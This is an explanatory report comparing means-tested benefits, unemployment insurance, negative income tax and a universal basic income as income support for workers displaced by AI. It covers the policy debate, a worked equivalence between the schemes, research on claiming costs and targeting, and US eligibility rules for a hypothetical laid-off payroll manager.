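# Means-tested benefits compared with a basic income as support for people whose work is automated

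## What is being compared, and who holds which view

Rich countries already pay cash to people of working age who do not have enough to live on. To get nearly all of these payments, people have to apply and usually have to show a low income, a record of past employment or a search for work. A basic income would go to everyone without these conditions. The idea is more than two centuries old, but AI has brought it back into politics because people who lose an occupation to automation may need support in larger numbers, and for longer, than the designers of existing benefits planned for. Whether a basic income would leave them much better off depends on who can claim existing benefits, who does claim them, how much they receive and when the payments stop.

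### Four kinds of payment

The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association that studies and promotes the idea, defines a basic income as regular cash for every individual, "without means-test or work requirement". This excludes one-off payments, food vouchers, and benefits that depend on a couple's joint income. The definition doesn't set an amount, so a payment too small to live on, such as £10 a week, would still be a basic income if every resident received it.

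A means-tested benefit depends on income, usually that of the whole household, and often on savings. For example, under Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people in the United Kingdom, officials assess a couple's earnings and savings together, so a person who loses a job may receive nothing if their partner keeps a well-paid one.

Social insurance is a payment that people earn through past contributions or employment, usually with no means test. Unemployment insurance in the United States replaces part of a laid-off worker's wage for up to 26 weeks in most states, according to *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* (Casselman, New York Times, 2026). A laid-off accountant with large savings and a rich spouse can draw it, but a graduate who has never held a job cannot.

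A negative income tax guarantees everyone a sum through the tax system and reduces it as income rises. If the guarantee is $12,000 a year and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no earnings receives $12,000, and someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, for a total of $17,000. The payment reaches zero at earnings of $24,000, and people above that point pay tax. No rich country runs a complete negative income tax for its working-age population. The nearest large example is the earned income tax credit in the United States, which *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites as an existing channel for income support to low- and moderate-income workers. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out any amount above the tax a person owes. But it has no guaranteed minimum and goes only to people with earnings, which is a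 serious gap if automation leaves someone without work for a whole tax year.

### Six tests of closeness to a basic income

Arguments over these payments often focus on a single feature, such as the means test. A system can resemble a basic income in one respect and differ from it in another, so it helps to separate six questions.

1. Who is covered? A basic income reaches everyone. Other payments miss people either because the rules shut them out or because entitled people do not claim. The take-up rate is the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it. Claiming costs hold it down: the time, money, effort and stigma involved in learning about a benefit, applying for it and keeping it. Failing to pay someone whom a programme should reach is an exclusion error, and paying someone whom it should not reach is an inclusion error.
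2. How much do they get? A basic income is the same for everyone, or varies only with something like age. Unemployment insurance follows the previous wage. The amount also has to keep up over time: *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that a fixed sum of money would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, and suggests tying it to total output or total capital.
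3. How soon does the money arrive? A basic income is already in payment on the day a job ends. A benefit that starts with a claim can start only after someone has processed the claim, and a tax credit may come once a year.
4. On what conditions? Conditionality means duties, such as searching for a job or working a minimum number of hours, that a claimant must meet and document. Someone who fails to meet them, or meets them and fails to prove it, can lose money.
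5. How fast does the payment shrink? The withdrawal rate is the amount of benefit lost for each extra unit of income. Under Universal Credit it is 55 pence for each extra pound of take-home earnings, once a household has used up any work allowance. The effective marginal tax rate adds taxes to this, and gives the whole share of an extra pound that the worker does not keep. An asset test works on savings instead, reducing or refusing a benefit above a limit. A basic income has no withdrawal rate of its own, but the taxes that finance it do rise with income, which is why it can leave people with the same money as a negative income tax.
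6. What does it cost to run? This means staff, computer systems, checks and appeals. It is separate from the gross cost, which is the total paid out, and from the net cost, which is what remains after subtracting the recipients' own extra taxes.

These tests measure how alike the policies are, not how good they are. For someone who has just lost a well-paid job, six months of unemployment insurance may be worth more than any basic income a government would be likely to pay. In the third year without work, the same person would probably prefer the basic income.

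### Positions in the AI debate

The 2026 evidence on AI and employment is mixed. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, cites US research that found weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI, 2026), a US think tank, calls the direct studies of young workers "fairly neutral". In Germany, the Institute for Employment Research has so far found no notable job losses from AI, according to ntv's *IAB-Studie* (2026).

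Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026) reports that Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to end 800,000 jobs in the country within 15 years and to create a similar number. Even if she is right, a bank clerk whose job disappears does not automatically get one of the new ones, and needs money to live on in the meantime.

The American welfare-policy writer Matt Bruenig defends familiar tools most confidently. *Labor-saving technologies and the welfare state* (Bruenig 2026), first published in the magazine The Argument as *AI could destroy the labor market*, argues that capitalist economies distribute income through work and ownership of capital, but capital is concentrated in few hands, many people cannot work at any given time, and those who can often move between jobs. Americans already go from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. AI would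 add to that number, but Bruenig thinks the remedy stays the same: generous unemployment benefits, plus child allowances, child care, education and health care that do not depend on a person's job or income. If AI profits become concentrated in a few companies, governments can tax those companies or take ownership stakes in them, though Bruenig thinks competition between models makes this unlikely.

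The programmes on the list are universal, and a child allowance for every family is close to a basic income for children, so Bruenig is not defending means-testing or the benefits that the United States and Britain have now. The difference from a basic income is that working-age adults would still receive cash only if they had lost a job. Bruenig also claims that the solutions are known, which does not mean they are already in place. Casselman reported that economists agree the US federal safety net is not ready for widespread job losses, and that labour experts warn unemployment insurance is unlikely to cover many of the workers most at risk. The comparison with ordinary job turnover works well if people who lose work to AI find other work within months, and much less well if they do not.

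Another article in The Argument, *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, argues more narrowly for repairing unemployment insurance. It concedes that some workers don't qualify and that some who do have trouble getting the money. It also rejects special schemes for people who lose work to AI, similar to Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. It argues that because nobody knows which jobs will go, it is safer to build a safety net that helps workers whatever the cause of their job loss.

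The recommendations in Anthropic's June 2026 framework depend on the unemployment rate. At around 5%, its main proposal is a capital account for every American, invested early so that it has time to grow. Anthropic says these accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term. Expanded unemployment insurance becomes the main proposal only at around 10% unemployment. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states at that point, because the existing triggers can take effect late and Congress has repeatedly had to supplement them with legislation. It would also add monthly payments for people who have exhausted their insurance and for new entrants to the workforce who can document that they have searched for work. It notes that many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that took months to implement emergency extensions during the pandemic.

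Anthropic's framework includes a universal basic income only in its most severe scenario, in which unemployment exceeds any historical peak. It is one option there alongside public wealth funds, worker shares in AI companies and larger capital accounts, and Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Some of the intermediate steps still move a long way towards a basic income. Under the framework, as people go years without work, benefits would converge on a common floor instead of following their old wages, and help would extend to people who never qualified for insurance. Anthropic also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one, by tying income more tightly to employment when that tie needs loosening. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a stake in how governments respond. It says it is willing to pay its share, and its *Policy on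 the AI Exponential* commits $200 million to research on policies of this kind.

Researchers at another AI developer, Google DeepMind, prefer a different instrument, the negative income tax. Their paper *Economic Policy for AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks) assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures in scenarios ranging from a mild shock to an economy with almost no human work. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around this tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. A negative income tax pays people more as their earnings fall, whether by a tenth or to nothing, so a government need not know in advance which scenario it is in. However, the paper ranks the measures using an automated evaluation by multiple software agents, which can compare designs without showing how a tax office would cope with them. Jacobs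 and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies in an essay also called *Economic Policy for AGI*.

Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* (2025) proposes running two systems side by side. One would give workers displaced by AI extended unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. The other would pay everyone a small cash dividend from a tax on the digital sector, which governments could raise if jobs became scarce across the economy. The design prepares for both limited displacement and widespread job loss, but the insurance system needs an official to decide whether AI, rather than a recession or poor management, caused someone's job loss. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* proposes estimating this indirectly, by weighting a worker rebate by an occupation's AI exposure, an industry's AI adoption and local job losses. Anthropic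 accepts that such payments are better targeted and harder to administer. A basic income avoids the problem because eligibility doesn't depend on why someone is out of work.

Advocates of a basic income also argue that people should have a secure income before a crisis in the labour market. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, written for BIEN, agrees on this with Kirsten Herrmann of the German group Mein Grundeinkommen. Mureithi also distinguishes two purposes of a basic income that the AI debate tends to confuse. It can compensate people for lost work, or it can give everybody a share of what AI produces, including people who never lose a job. Even a perfectly functioning unemployment benefit would not achieve the second purpose. Mureithi does not offer basic income as a replacement for public services or worker protections.

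Commentary collected on the website of the Economic Security Project, a US group that advocates a basic income, acknowledges that using one to answer mass AI unemployment would take "a massive leap forward in the American welfare state". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* calls the policy expensive and possibly harmful to productivity and labour supply, but accepts that some form of it may become necessary if machines take over all or nearly all work.

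The heads of AI companies support a basic income less firmly than it can appear. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) collects their statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic names a universal basic income as one possible mechanism if job losses turn out to be large and permanent. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" in a world without poverty, which is more a forecast than a policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough, and favours giving citizens an ownership stake through public wealth funds, or a share of computing power.

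Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants to keep examining a basic income as a response to AI's disruption of the labour market, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz then hinted at the government's digital summit that he was sympathetic to the idea, as Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) reported in November. Neither report describes a proposal with an amount or a date.

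Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute, a conservative US think tank, and the former US senator Phil Gramm oppose most of the measures others in this debate want. In their Wall Street Journal article, *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, they reject new training programmes, unemployment assistance, income supplements and a guaranteed minimum income. They argue that new technology makes a society richer by freeing labour and capital for better uses, and that the gain is larger the more smoothly people move to new work. They say past efforts to cushion such moves did little for the workers concerned and raised the cost for everyone, and that new ones could idle millions.

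Anthropic interprets the evidence differently, citing research on the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. But those were emergencies when jobs were scarce, and the benefits might do more harm when employers are hiring. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* contends that discouraging some people from working matters less as the economy needs less human labour. Solon and Gramm's objection is therefore strongest if AI creates plenty of new jobs, and much weaker if it does not.

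## Theory: when a means-tested benefit and a basic income pay the same

Each person in a country can end up with exactly the same amount of money under a means-tested benefit as under a basic income. A government can pay a basic income to high earners and take it back in tax, which leaves them with as much as if a means test had excluded them. Whether the two policies differ in practice depends on details that the simplest version of the theory leaves out.

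### The equivalence

Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income B and taxes all earnings at a flat rate t. Someone who earns y pays ty in tax and is left with B + (1 − t)y.

Suppose the government pays B in full only to people with no earnings, and withdraws it at rate t. Someone who earns y receives a benefit of B − ty, so their total income is again B + (1 − t)y. The benefit reaches zero at earnings of B/t, the break-even income. The government taxes only earnings above this level, also at rate t. Someone who earns more than B/t therefore pays t(y − B/t), or ty − B, and is again left with B + (1 − t)y. This is the same formula as under the basic income at every level of earnings, so nobody gains or loses from a switch between the two schemes.

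If B is $12,000 a year and t is 40%, the break-even income is $30,000. The sums for people who earn $0, $20,000 and $50,000 a year are as follows.

| Earnings | Basic income received | Tax under basic income | Means-tested benefit received | Tax under means test | Left with, in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
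| $50,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $8,000 | $42,000 |
| Total | $36,000 | $28,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | $78,000 |

The means-tested scheme in the table is a negative income tax. Milton Friedman, the economist who popularised that tax, accepted that it can pay the same as a basic income. The World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017) quotes his example, in which a basic income of 1,000 units with a 20% tax matches a negative income tax with an exemption of 5,000. *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich* compares two plans. The first gives the needy $1,000 a month, phased out at 20 cents per dollar, and is funded by a 20% tax on income above $60,000 a year. The second gives everyone $1,000 a month and taxes all income at 20%. The break-even income is $60,000 in both plans, so they match too.

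The match requires the benefit's withdrawal rate to equal the tax rate, as Paulus (2016) points out in *The antipoverty performance of universal and means-tested benefits with costly take-up*. Existing benefits usually shrink faster than that, but a basic income can still match them if the government replaces the flat tax with one that has a higher rate on low earnings. For example, suppose a guarantee of $12,000 shrinks by 60 cents per dollar earned and ends at earnings of $20,000, with a 30% tax on earnings above that. A basic income of $12,000 leaves people with the same income if the government taxes the first $20,000 of earnings at 60% and the rest at 30%. In *Universal Basic Income already is a targeted system*, the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle states a general theorem that a basic income can reproduce the net effect of any means-tested benefit, given the right changes to the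 tax code.

The two schemes also give people the same incentive to work. All three people in the table keep 60 cents of an extra dollar earned under either scheme. Hanna and Olken note in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (2018) that someone's marginal tax rate has to rise to pay for a basic income.

### Gross and net cost

The basic income in the table has more than twice the gross cost of the means-tested benefit but the same net cost of $8,000, which the government has to raise elsewhere. The basic income pays out $36,000 and is accompanied by $28,000 in tax from the same three people, while the means-tested benefit pays out $16,000 and is accompanied by $8,000 in tax.

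The problem with gross figures is clearer if we add a fourth person who also earns $50,000. The gross cost of the basic income rises to $48,000, while the means-tested benefit still costs $16,000. Under either scheme, the fourth person pays $8,000 more in tax than they receive, so the net cost of each is now zero. In both, $16,000 moves from the two high earners to the two people below the break-even income. Each further high earner would add $12,000 to the gross cost of the basic income without making it harder to afford.

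Estimates for real countries show the same gap. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The economics of a Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates that paying every working-age adult in Britain about £400 a month would cost over £200 billion a year, more than the budget of the National Health Service. It adds that much of the extra tax would come from the people receiving the payment. For the United States, the World Economic Forum article puts the gross cost at around $3 trillion and net transfers at around $900 billion. The net figure better measures how much the policy redistributes.

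Some economists object to quoting the net cost of a basic income. Econlib's *The hardest problem in public policy* accepts that the two ways of providing a basic income are effectively identical, but argues that nobody describes the cost of Social Security, the US state pension, by its net redistribution. The objection is fair in that a net figure for a basic income should not be compared with a gross figure for a pension, but it does not justify comparing $36,000 with $16,000.

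Gross cost still matters because the government has to collect the money and pay it out. In the table, income tax starts at the first dollar of earnings under the basic income and at $30,000 under the means test, and voters may well notice only the tax. *Universal Basic Income Is Just a Negative Income Tax*, from the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, calls a basic income the version with a "leaky bucket", economists' term for money lost on the way from rich to poor. The two schemes create the same incentives, so any extra loss must come from collecting and paying out the larger sums, or from people who take the payment and evade the tax.

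*Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari* compares the two policies in a model of the US economy. The best basic income in the model pays everyone 7.2% of average income, while a negative income tax costing 2.3% of GDP does about as well for average welfare. The negative income tax is a different policy from the basic income, since it is generous to the very poor and phases out quickly. But part of the gap in cost arises because the 7.2% is a gross figure, which includes money that better-off people pay back in tax.

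### What the equivalence takes for granted

The two schemes pay the same only if everyone entitled to the means-tested benefit receives it and the government knows each person's income as soon as it changes. The government must also assess people individually instead of as couples, ignore their savings, and not require them to look for work or do anything else in return. Existing means-tested benefits usually fail to meet several of these conditions.

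The first issue is take-up. If the worker on $20,000 never claims the $4,000 benefit, they have $20,000 to live on instead of $24,000. If the person with no earnings never claims, they lose all $12,000. Missed claims also reduce the net cost of the means-tested scheme. If the $4,000 goes unclaimed, that cost falls from $8,000 to $4,000, and a careless comparison would count the drop as efficiency.

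Nettle suggests sorting benefits by whether people have to apply for them instead of by whether they are targeted. Under an "absent by default" system people get nothing until they apply, and under a "present by default" system they get the money automatically. A basic income can be paid automatically only if the government has a complete list of residents and a way to pay each of them. Hanna and Olken cite evidence that take-up is incomplete even in US programmes for which everyone is eligible.

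Delay does the most harm to people who lose a job suddenly. Suppose the worker on $50,000 is laid off at the end of June, after earning $25,000. Both schemes leave that worker with $27,000 for the year, made up of $21,000 in take-home pay from January to June and $6,000 in support for the second half. The basic income pays the $6,000 at $1,000 a month from July. A negative income tax that settles up once a year pays it after December, as a $4,000 refund of overpaid tax and a $2,000 benefit, so the worker goes six months without any income.

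People wait longer for a means-tested benefit when the government relies on old tax returns. The International Growth Centre (2025), a development research organisation, notes that the United States used previous years' returns to target its pandemic aid. Under such a rule, someone who earned $50,000 last year would count as too well-off for the benefit throughout their first year without work. The centre also notes that payroll taxes leave a record of job loss that unemployment insurance can use, so governments can respond faster. A basic income needs up-to-date income data only for collecting tax, so late data would delay tax revenue without delaying payments to people who lose their jobs.

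Assessing couples together can change how much they get and who gets it. Suppose the person with no earnings lives with the person on $50,000. Under the basic income they have $54,000 between them, and $12,000 of it is paid to the partner without work. A means test that adds up their earnings and doubles the guarantee to $24,000 also leaves them with $54,000, but only $4,000 of it is benefit. If the government sets a couple's guarantee at $18,000 because two people share a kitchen and a heating bill, they have $48,000, which is $6,000 less. Under either means test, the partner who lost a job depends more on the other's wage than under the basic income.

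An asset test penalises people who saved. Under a $10,000 limit, a laid-off worker with $20,000 in the bank who spends $1,000 a month would wait ten months for a benefit of $1,000 a month, and so receive $2,000 in the first year instead of $12,000. A colleague who had the same salary but saved none of it would receive the full $12,000, starting immediately.

With a work condition, the person with no earnings can lose $1,000 for each month without a documented job search. Someone who leaves the labour market to look after a parent could lose all $12,000. The Institute for Fiscal Studies regards such conditions, rather than the means test, as the more substantive difference between Universal Credit and a basic income. In the example, each person who moves from no work to a $20,000 job improves the public accounts by $8,000 under either scheme, so removing a work condition costs taxpayers money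 if the condition leads people to make that move. If AI has left too few jobs to search for, enforcing the condition does little except cut people's income.

### Why a government might make claiming hard

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* that the burden of claiming a means-tested benefit can help the people the benefit is for. In their model, the government wants to help people with low earning ability but can observe only earnings. An able person can therefore work less, look poor and collect the payment. The risk of attracting such "impostors" limits how generous the government can be.

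In their numerical example, two workers have the same tastes, but one earns twice as much per unit of effort. If the poorer worker may earn as much as they like, the government can transfer at most 1.25 units of income before the richer worker finds it worthwhile to pose as poor. If it limits the transfer to people earning 3.6 or less, which is below what the poorer worker would choose to earn, posing becomes less attractive and the transfer can rise to 1.575. The larger transfer more than makes up for the cap on earnings, so the poorer worker ends up better off.

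The argument extends to hurdles that produce nothing of value, which Nichols and Zeckhauser call ordeals. Suppose a payment gives one applicant 100 units of wellbeing and another only 10. If filling in a tedious form reduces wellbeing by 11 units, the second applicant won't apply and the first is left with a gain of 89. The government saves one payment, but the first applicant loses 11 units and the second loses 10, so the form is justified only if the saved money adds more than 21 units of wellbeing elsewhere. It could easily do that if it went to another person as needy as the first applicant, but it is less likely to if it funds a general tax cut.

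A hurdle also has to burden impostors substantially more than intended recipients, according to Nichols and Zeckhauser. They concede that any workable set of restrictions will miss some impostors and turn away some people in need. They add that their two-person examples probably exaggerate the gains, and they leave out administrative costs. A day in a queue costs a well-paid consultant a day's fees and an unemployed person much less, which supports using queues. But a consultant can fill in a complicated form quickly, while someone who is ill or reads with difficulty may give up.

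Automation weakens the argument in another way. The impostor in the model still has a high earning ability and hides it. An accountant whose skills have lost their market value no longer has that ability, so a rule meant to screen out able people who choose not to work will burden the accountant without improving the targeting.

In *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits* (2008; journal version 2011), Kleven and Kopczuk start from a different reason for complexity, which is that officials need information. Each extra document or interview gives officials a more accurate picture of an applicant, but takes the applicant time and effort. People apply only if their chance of success makes this worthwhile. Someone who cares only about the average outcome, and has a 60% chance of getting a $1,000 benefit, won't apply if they value the money, time and effort it takes at more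 than $600. Those who don't apply include eligible people whose circumstances are hard to prove, such as those who speak the language poorly or don't know the procedures.

Kleven and Kopczuk divide exclusion errors into two kinds, eligible people who don't apply and eligible applicants whom officials reject, and weigh both against inclusion errors, which are awards to ineligible people. More rigorous checks reduce wrongful rejections, but more people never apply. For US disability insurance, Kleven and Kopczuk cite estimated rates of about 60% for wrongful rejections and 20% for wrongful awards, so such checks can be burdensome and still inaccurate.

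The best design in the model depends on the budget. Kleven and Kopczuk simulate 1,000 poor people and 1,000 somewhat better-off ones, with a minimum benefit of 1 unit each. With a budget of up to about 810 units, the government can exclude all the better-off people, but it doesn't reach all the poor. With 2,000 units, it can pay everyone and abolish the test. Between those amounts, the best programme is highly complex and makes all three kinds of error, and the trouble of applying cancels out between 35% and 65% of the benefit's value. A larger budget makes the formal rules more lenient, but applying remains complex until the benefit is universal.

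These results favour targeting when money is short and most people do not need help, and a universal benefit when the budget comes close to covering everyone. Large-scale job loss would shrink the difference in cost between the two, because more people would need help. If 1,500 of the 2,000 people were poor, paying everyone would cost a third more than a perfectly targeted scheme, instead of twice as much. But the model leaves out where the money comes from, and a country with such job losses would have fewer earners to tax.

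"Best" here also means only paying as many poor people as possible. The government in the model ignores the trouble it causes them and the wages of its officials. Kleven and Kopczuk offer the model as an explanation of how governments behave rather than as advice. A government that gave weight to claimants' losses of up to 65% would rely less on complexity.

### Universal and means-tested benefits when claiming is costly

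Paulus does count that loss. The paper simulates 10,000 hypothetical people who have different wages and choose how much to work. It compares a basic income and flat tax with a means-tested benefit that adds an extra withdrawal rate to the tax rate. If both rates are 30%, a benefit recipient loses 60 cents of each additional dollar earned.

Even when claiming is free, the basic income produces less poverty and higher average wellbeing than the means-tested benefit for every combination of rates in the simulations. The means-tested benefit leads more people to stop working or to work less, which leaves less income to tax. But when the general tax rate is low and the withdrawal rate fairly high, the means-tested benefit pays more to people without work, including those who cannot find a job, because it spends less on everyone else.

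Adding claiming costs lowers measured poverty under means-testing or leaves it about the same. Claiming becomes less attractive, so people work more, and the higher tax revenue pays for a larger benefit. In one version, in which claimants value each dollar of benefit at only 50 cents, people fall less far below the poverty line under the means-tested scheme than under the basic income.

Paulus gives good reasons not to take this as a defence of red tape. Most of the original claimants are worse off. The ordinary poverty measure counts the money they receive but ignores the burden of claiming it. When Paulus subtracts that burden, the basic income generally does better again. The 50-cent figure is also probably too low. At 90 cents, the means-tested scheme loses its advantage even on the ordinary measure.

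The surprising result also assumes that people can find more work whenever they want it, since the model leaves out employers' demand for labour. For workers whose occupation has disappeared, a less attractive benefit may lower their income without leading them to work more.

Other theoretical work that Paulus reviews favours neither approach overall. Kesselman and Garfinkel found in 1978 that the two differed little in economic efficiency, and thought the universal one might be preferable because it is easier to run. Besley calculated in 1990 that the burden of claiming means-tested benefits could make universal benefits the better choice, but that it would have to be fairly heavy if earnings stayed fixed. Besley and Coate showed in 1995 that the cheapest way to bring everyone up to a target income uses a means test with a withdrawal rate below 100%. A government that wants to relieve poverty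 at the lowest cost therefore has more reason to target benefits than one that also cares about people's time and effort.

### Targeting with poor income data

The strongest result in favour of targeting comes from Hanna and Olken's study of Indonesia and Peru, where governments know very little about what people earn. In Indonesia, 87.5% of employed people earn too little to owe income tax, as do 79% in Peru. Officials there visit households, record things like roofing material and refrigerators, and use a formula to predict how poor each family is. Hanna and Olken tested such formulas on surveys of about 264,000 Indonesian and 46,000 Peruvian households, using half of each sample to build the formula and the other half to check it.

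The predictions were rough enough that, to reach 80% of the intended households, a programme would also have to pay between 22% and 31% of those it was not meant for. Yet when Hanna and Olken fixed the total budget and gave extra weight to money received by the poorest, narrow targeting did far better than paying everyone, because the people it reached received so much more. The best programme covered about 19% of people in Indonesia and 18% in Peru, and missed more than half of the poor in both countries. Dropping the test would have saved only 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru.

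This conclusion does not carry over directly to the United States or Britain, for the reason shown in the worked example. A basic income is targeted at the poor by taxing it back from people with higher incomes. In Indonesia and Peru most people pay no income tax, so a family near the middle of the income distribution keeps as much of a universal payment as one at the bottom. A rich country with a working income tax can recover the payment from families who don't need it.

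Hanna and Olken also measured poverty at a single moment, and they warn that errors grow as people's circumstances change between surveys, about three years apart. A bank clerk who lost a job last month still owns the refrigerator that makes the household look well off. Hanna and Olken also describe an experiment in which some Indonesian communities chose the beneficiaries. The communities tended to judge earning potential instead of current income, so they ranked educated people as better off than their incomes implied. This usually makes sense, but it would count against someone whose education had just lost its value because of AI.

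The assumption of a fixed budget may not hold. Hanna and Olken accept that voters may pay for a larger programme if they receive something from it, which would make universal benefits more attractive. Paulus cites research by Korpi and Palme along the same lines. But Paulus also cites a model by Cremer and Roeder in which voters prefer a generous means-tested benefit that reaches the middle class, and a fully universal benefit fails to win a majority.

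## Eligibility rules: what a worker displaced by automation can claim

How far existing benefits fall short of a basic income depends heavily on who is claiming. The example here is a payroll manager aged 45 whose employer automates the department and ends the job on 30 November 2026. The manager has no children and owns a home with a partner who works full-time. In the American case, the manager earned $72,000 a year, the partner earns $48,000, and they have $25,000 in savings. In the British case, the figures are £36,000, £30,000 and £20,000. The calculations cover 24 months without work, use the rates in force in December 2026, ignore severance pay, and count wages and benefits before tax.

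### Unemployment insurance in the United States

The manager's best claim is for unemployment insurance. Each state checks earnings over a base period of about a year, and sets its own maximum weekly payment and number of weeks. Illinois requires $1,600 of wages in the base period, with at least $440 of it earned outside the highest-paid quarter, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026). The manager easily meets this requirement. Illinois pays 47% of the average weekly wage, which would be $651 for the manager, but caps the payment at $628 for someone without dependants. Over 26 weeks this comes to $16,328, or about $2,721 a month for six months. The partner's salary and the couple's savings don't affect eligibility or the amount paid.

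The same person with the same salary would do very differently elsewhere.

| State | Weekly payment | Maximum weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | $692 | 30 | $20,760 |
| Illinois | $628 | 26 | $16,328 |
| Iowa | $622 | 16 | $9,952 |
| Mississippi | $235 | 26 | $6,110 |
| Florida | $275 | 12 | $3,300 |

Massachusetts is the only state that pays unemployment benefits for more than 26 weeks, and only because unemployment in one of its metropolitan areas has been above 5.1%, according to *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a US think tank. CBPP also notes that in many states with a 26-week maximum, the number of weeks depends on past earnings, so people with a patchy year of work get fewer.

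Several states, including Florida, Georgia and Tennessee, also tie the number of weeks of benefits to the state's unemployment rate. That makes sense in a recession, when jobs are scarce for everyone. But it works badly for a payroll manager whose occupation is disappearing while builders and nurses are still in demand, because the state's overall rate may hardly move.

Freelancers and other self-employed people generally cannot claim. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a common national standard with higher payments, longer duration, and wider eligibility. Based on the figures above, a standard set at Illinois's level would give the manager in Florida $13,000 more.

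### When the insurance runs out

From the seventh month, the manager has to turn to programmes for people on low incomes. One is SNAP, the federal programme that gives households money for groceries. USDA's *SNAP* (2026), the Department of Agriculture's annual update, lists a gross income limit of $2,345 a month for a two-person household outside Alaska and Hawaii. The partner earns $4,000, so the couple get nothing. If the partner lost that job too, they could still fail the federal asset test, which sets a limit of $3,000 for most households. Many states have used an option in the law to waive this test, so whether the couple qualify would depend on where they live.

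Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, doesn't test the savings of working-age adults who qualify on income alone. Most states cover these adults up to 138% of the federal poverty level, according to *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. That limit is now about $2,489 a month for two people, so the partner's wage rules out Medicaid as well.

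Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the main cash programme for poor families, is for households with children. Supplemental Security Income pays up to $994 a month, but only to people who are disabled, blind or at least 65. Applicants can have no more than $2,000 in countable assets, or $3,000 for a couple. If the manager became too ill to work, the couple would have to spend nearly all their savings to meet that limit, and the partner's wage would probably still disqualify them.

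Unemployment insurance does not count as earnings, so it does not qualify anyone for the earned income tax credit. A single person without children gets less than $700 a year from the credit even when working. A couple with children can qualify on one partner's wages, and the credit may grow when the other partner loses a job, but the money comes with the next year's tax refund.

The manager therefore receives nothing from month 7 to month 24. The $16,328 of insurance replaces 11% of the $144,000 in pay lost over the two years.

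### The work requirements of the 2025 law

Suppose a colleague in the same department in Illinois earned the same salary but is single, rents a flat and has no savings. The colleague receives the same unemployment insurance, $2,721 a month, which is above the one-person income limits for SNAP ($1,729 gross) and Medicaid (about $1,835). In month 7 the colleague's income falls to zero, and both programmes become available. SNAP pays a single person at most $306 a month.

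But the colleague can soon lose this too, because the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, tightened SNAP's work rules and introduced a national work requirement in Medicaid.

SNAP limits some adults to three months of benefits in any three years unless they work, volunteer or take part in a work programme for at least 80 hours a month. The 2025 law raised the upper age for this limit from 54 to 64. Parents are now exempt only if they have a child under 14 in the household, and states can request a waiver only for areas where unemployment is above 10%, with a different test for Alaska and Hawaii. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2026) describes these rules. The law also ended exemptions for veterans, homeless people and young adults who had left foster care, according to Fox Business'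 *New SNAP work requirements take effect in more states under Trump-backed law*.

Adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify for Medicaid through its expansion to people on low incomes must now show 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, or study at least half-time. They can also meet the requirement by earning at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. The *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), issued by CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, sets out the details. New applicants must generally meet the requirement for at least one month before they apply. If a state cannot verify that someone has complied, it gives them 30 days to prove it or show that they are exempt. Exempt groups include disabled people, pregnant women and parents of children under 14.

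By early December 2026, the SNAP work rules were in force in most of the country, with some places to follow in 2027, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Medicaid was further behind. Nebraska began on 1 May and Montana planned to follow in July, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. Georgia already had its own requirement under an earlier agreement with the federal government. Iowa chose 1 December as the date when people on its expansion programme would have to start proving that they work or do something else that qualifies, according to Krebs's *Iowa Medicaid work requirements go into effect on Dec. 1* (2026).

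Most other states must start applying the requirement on 1 January 2027. The Trump administration is letting them wait until 1 July to refuse or remove people, but they must decide by 11 December whether to wait. ABC News found that about a dozen planned to use the extra time. Iowa declined it. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes. Seven states, including Texas and Florida, have no such requirement because they never expanded Medicaid, but single adults without children generally cannot get Medicaid there.

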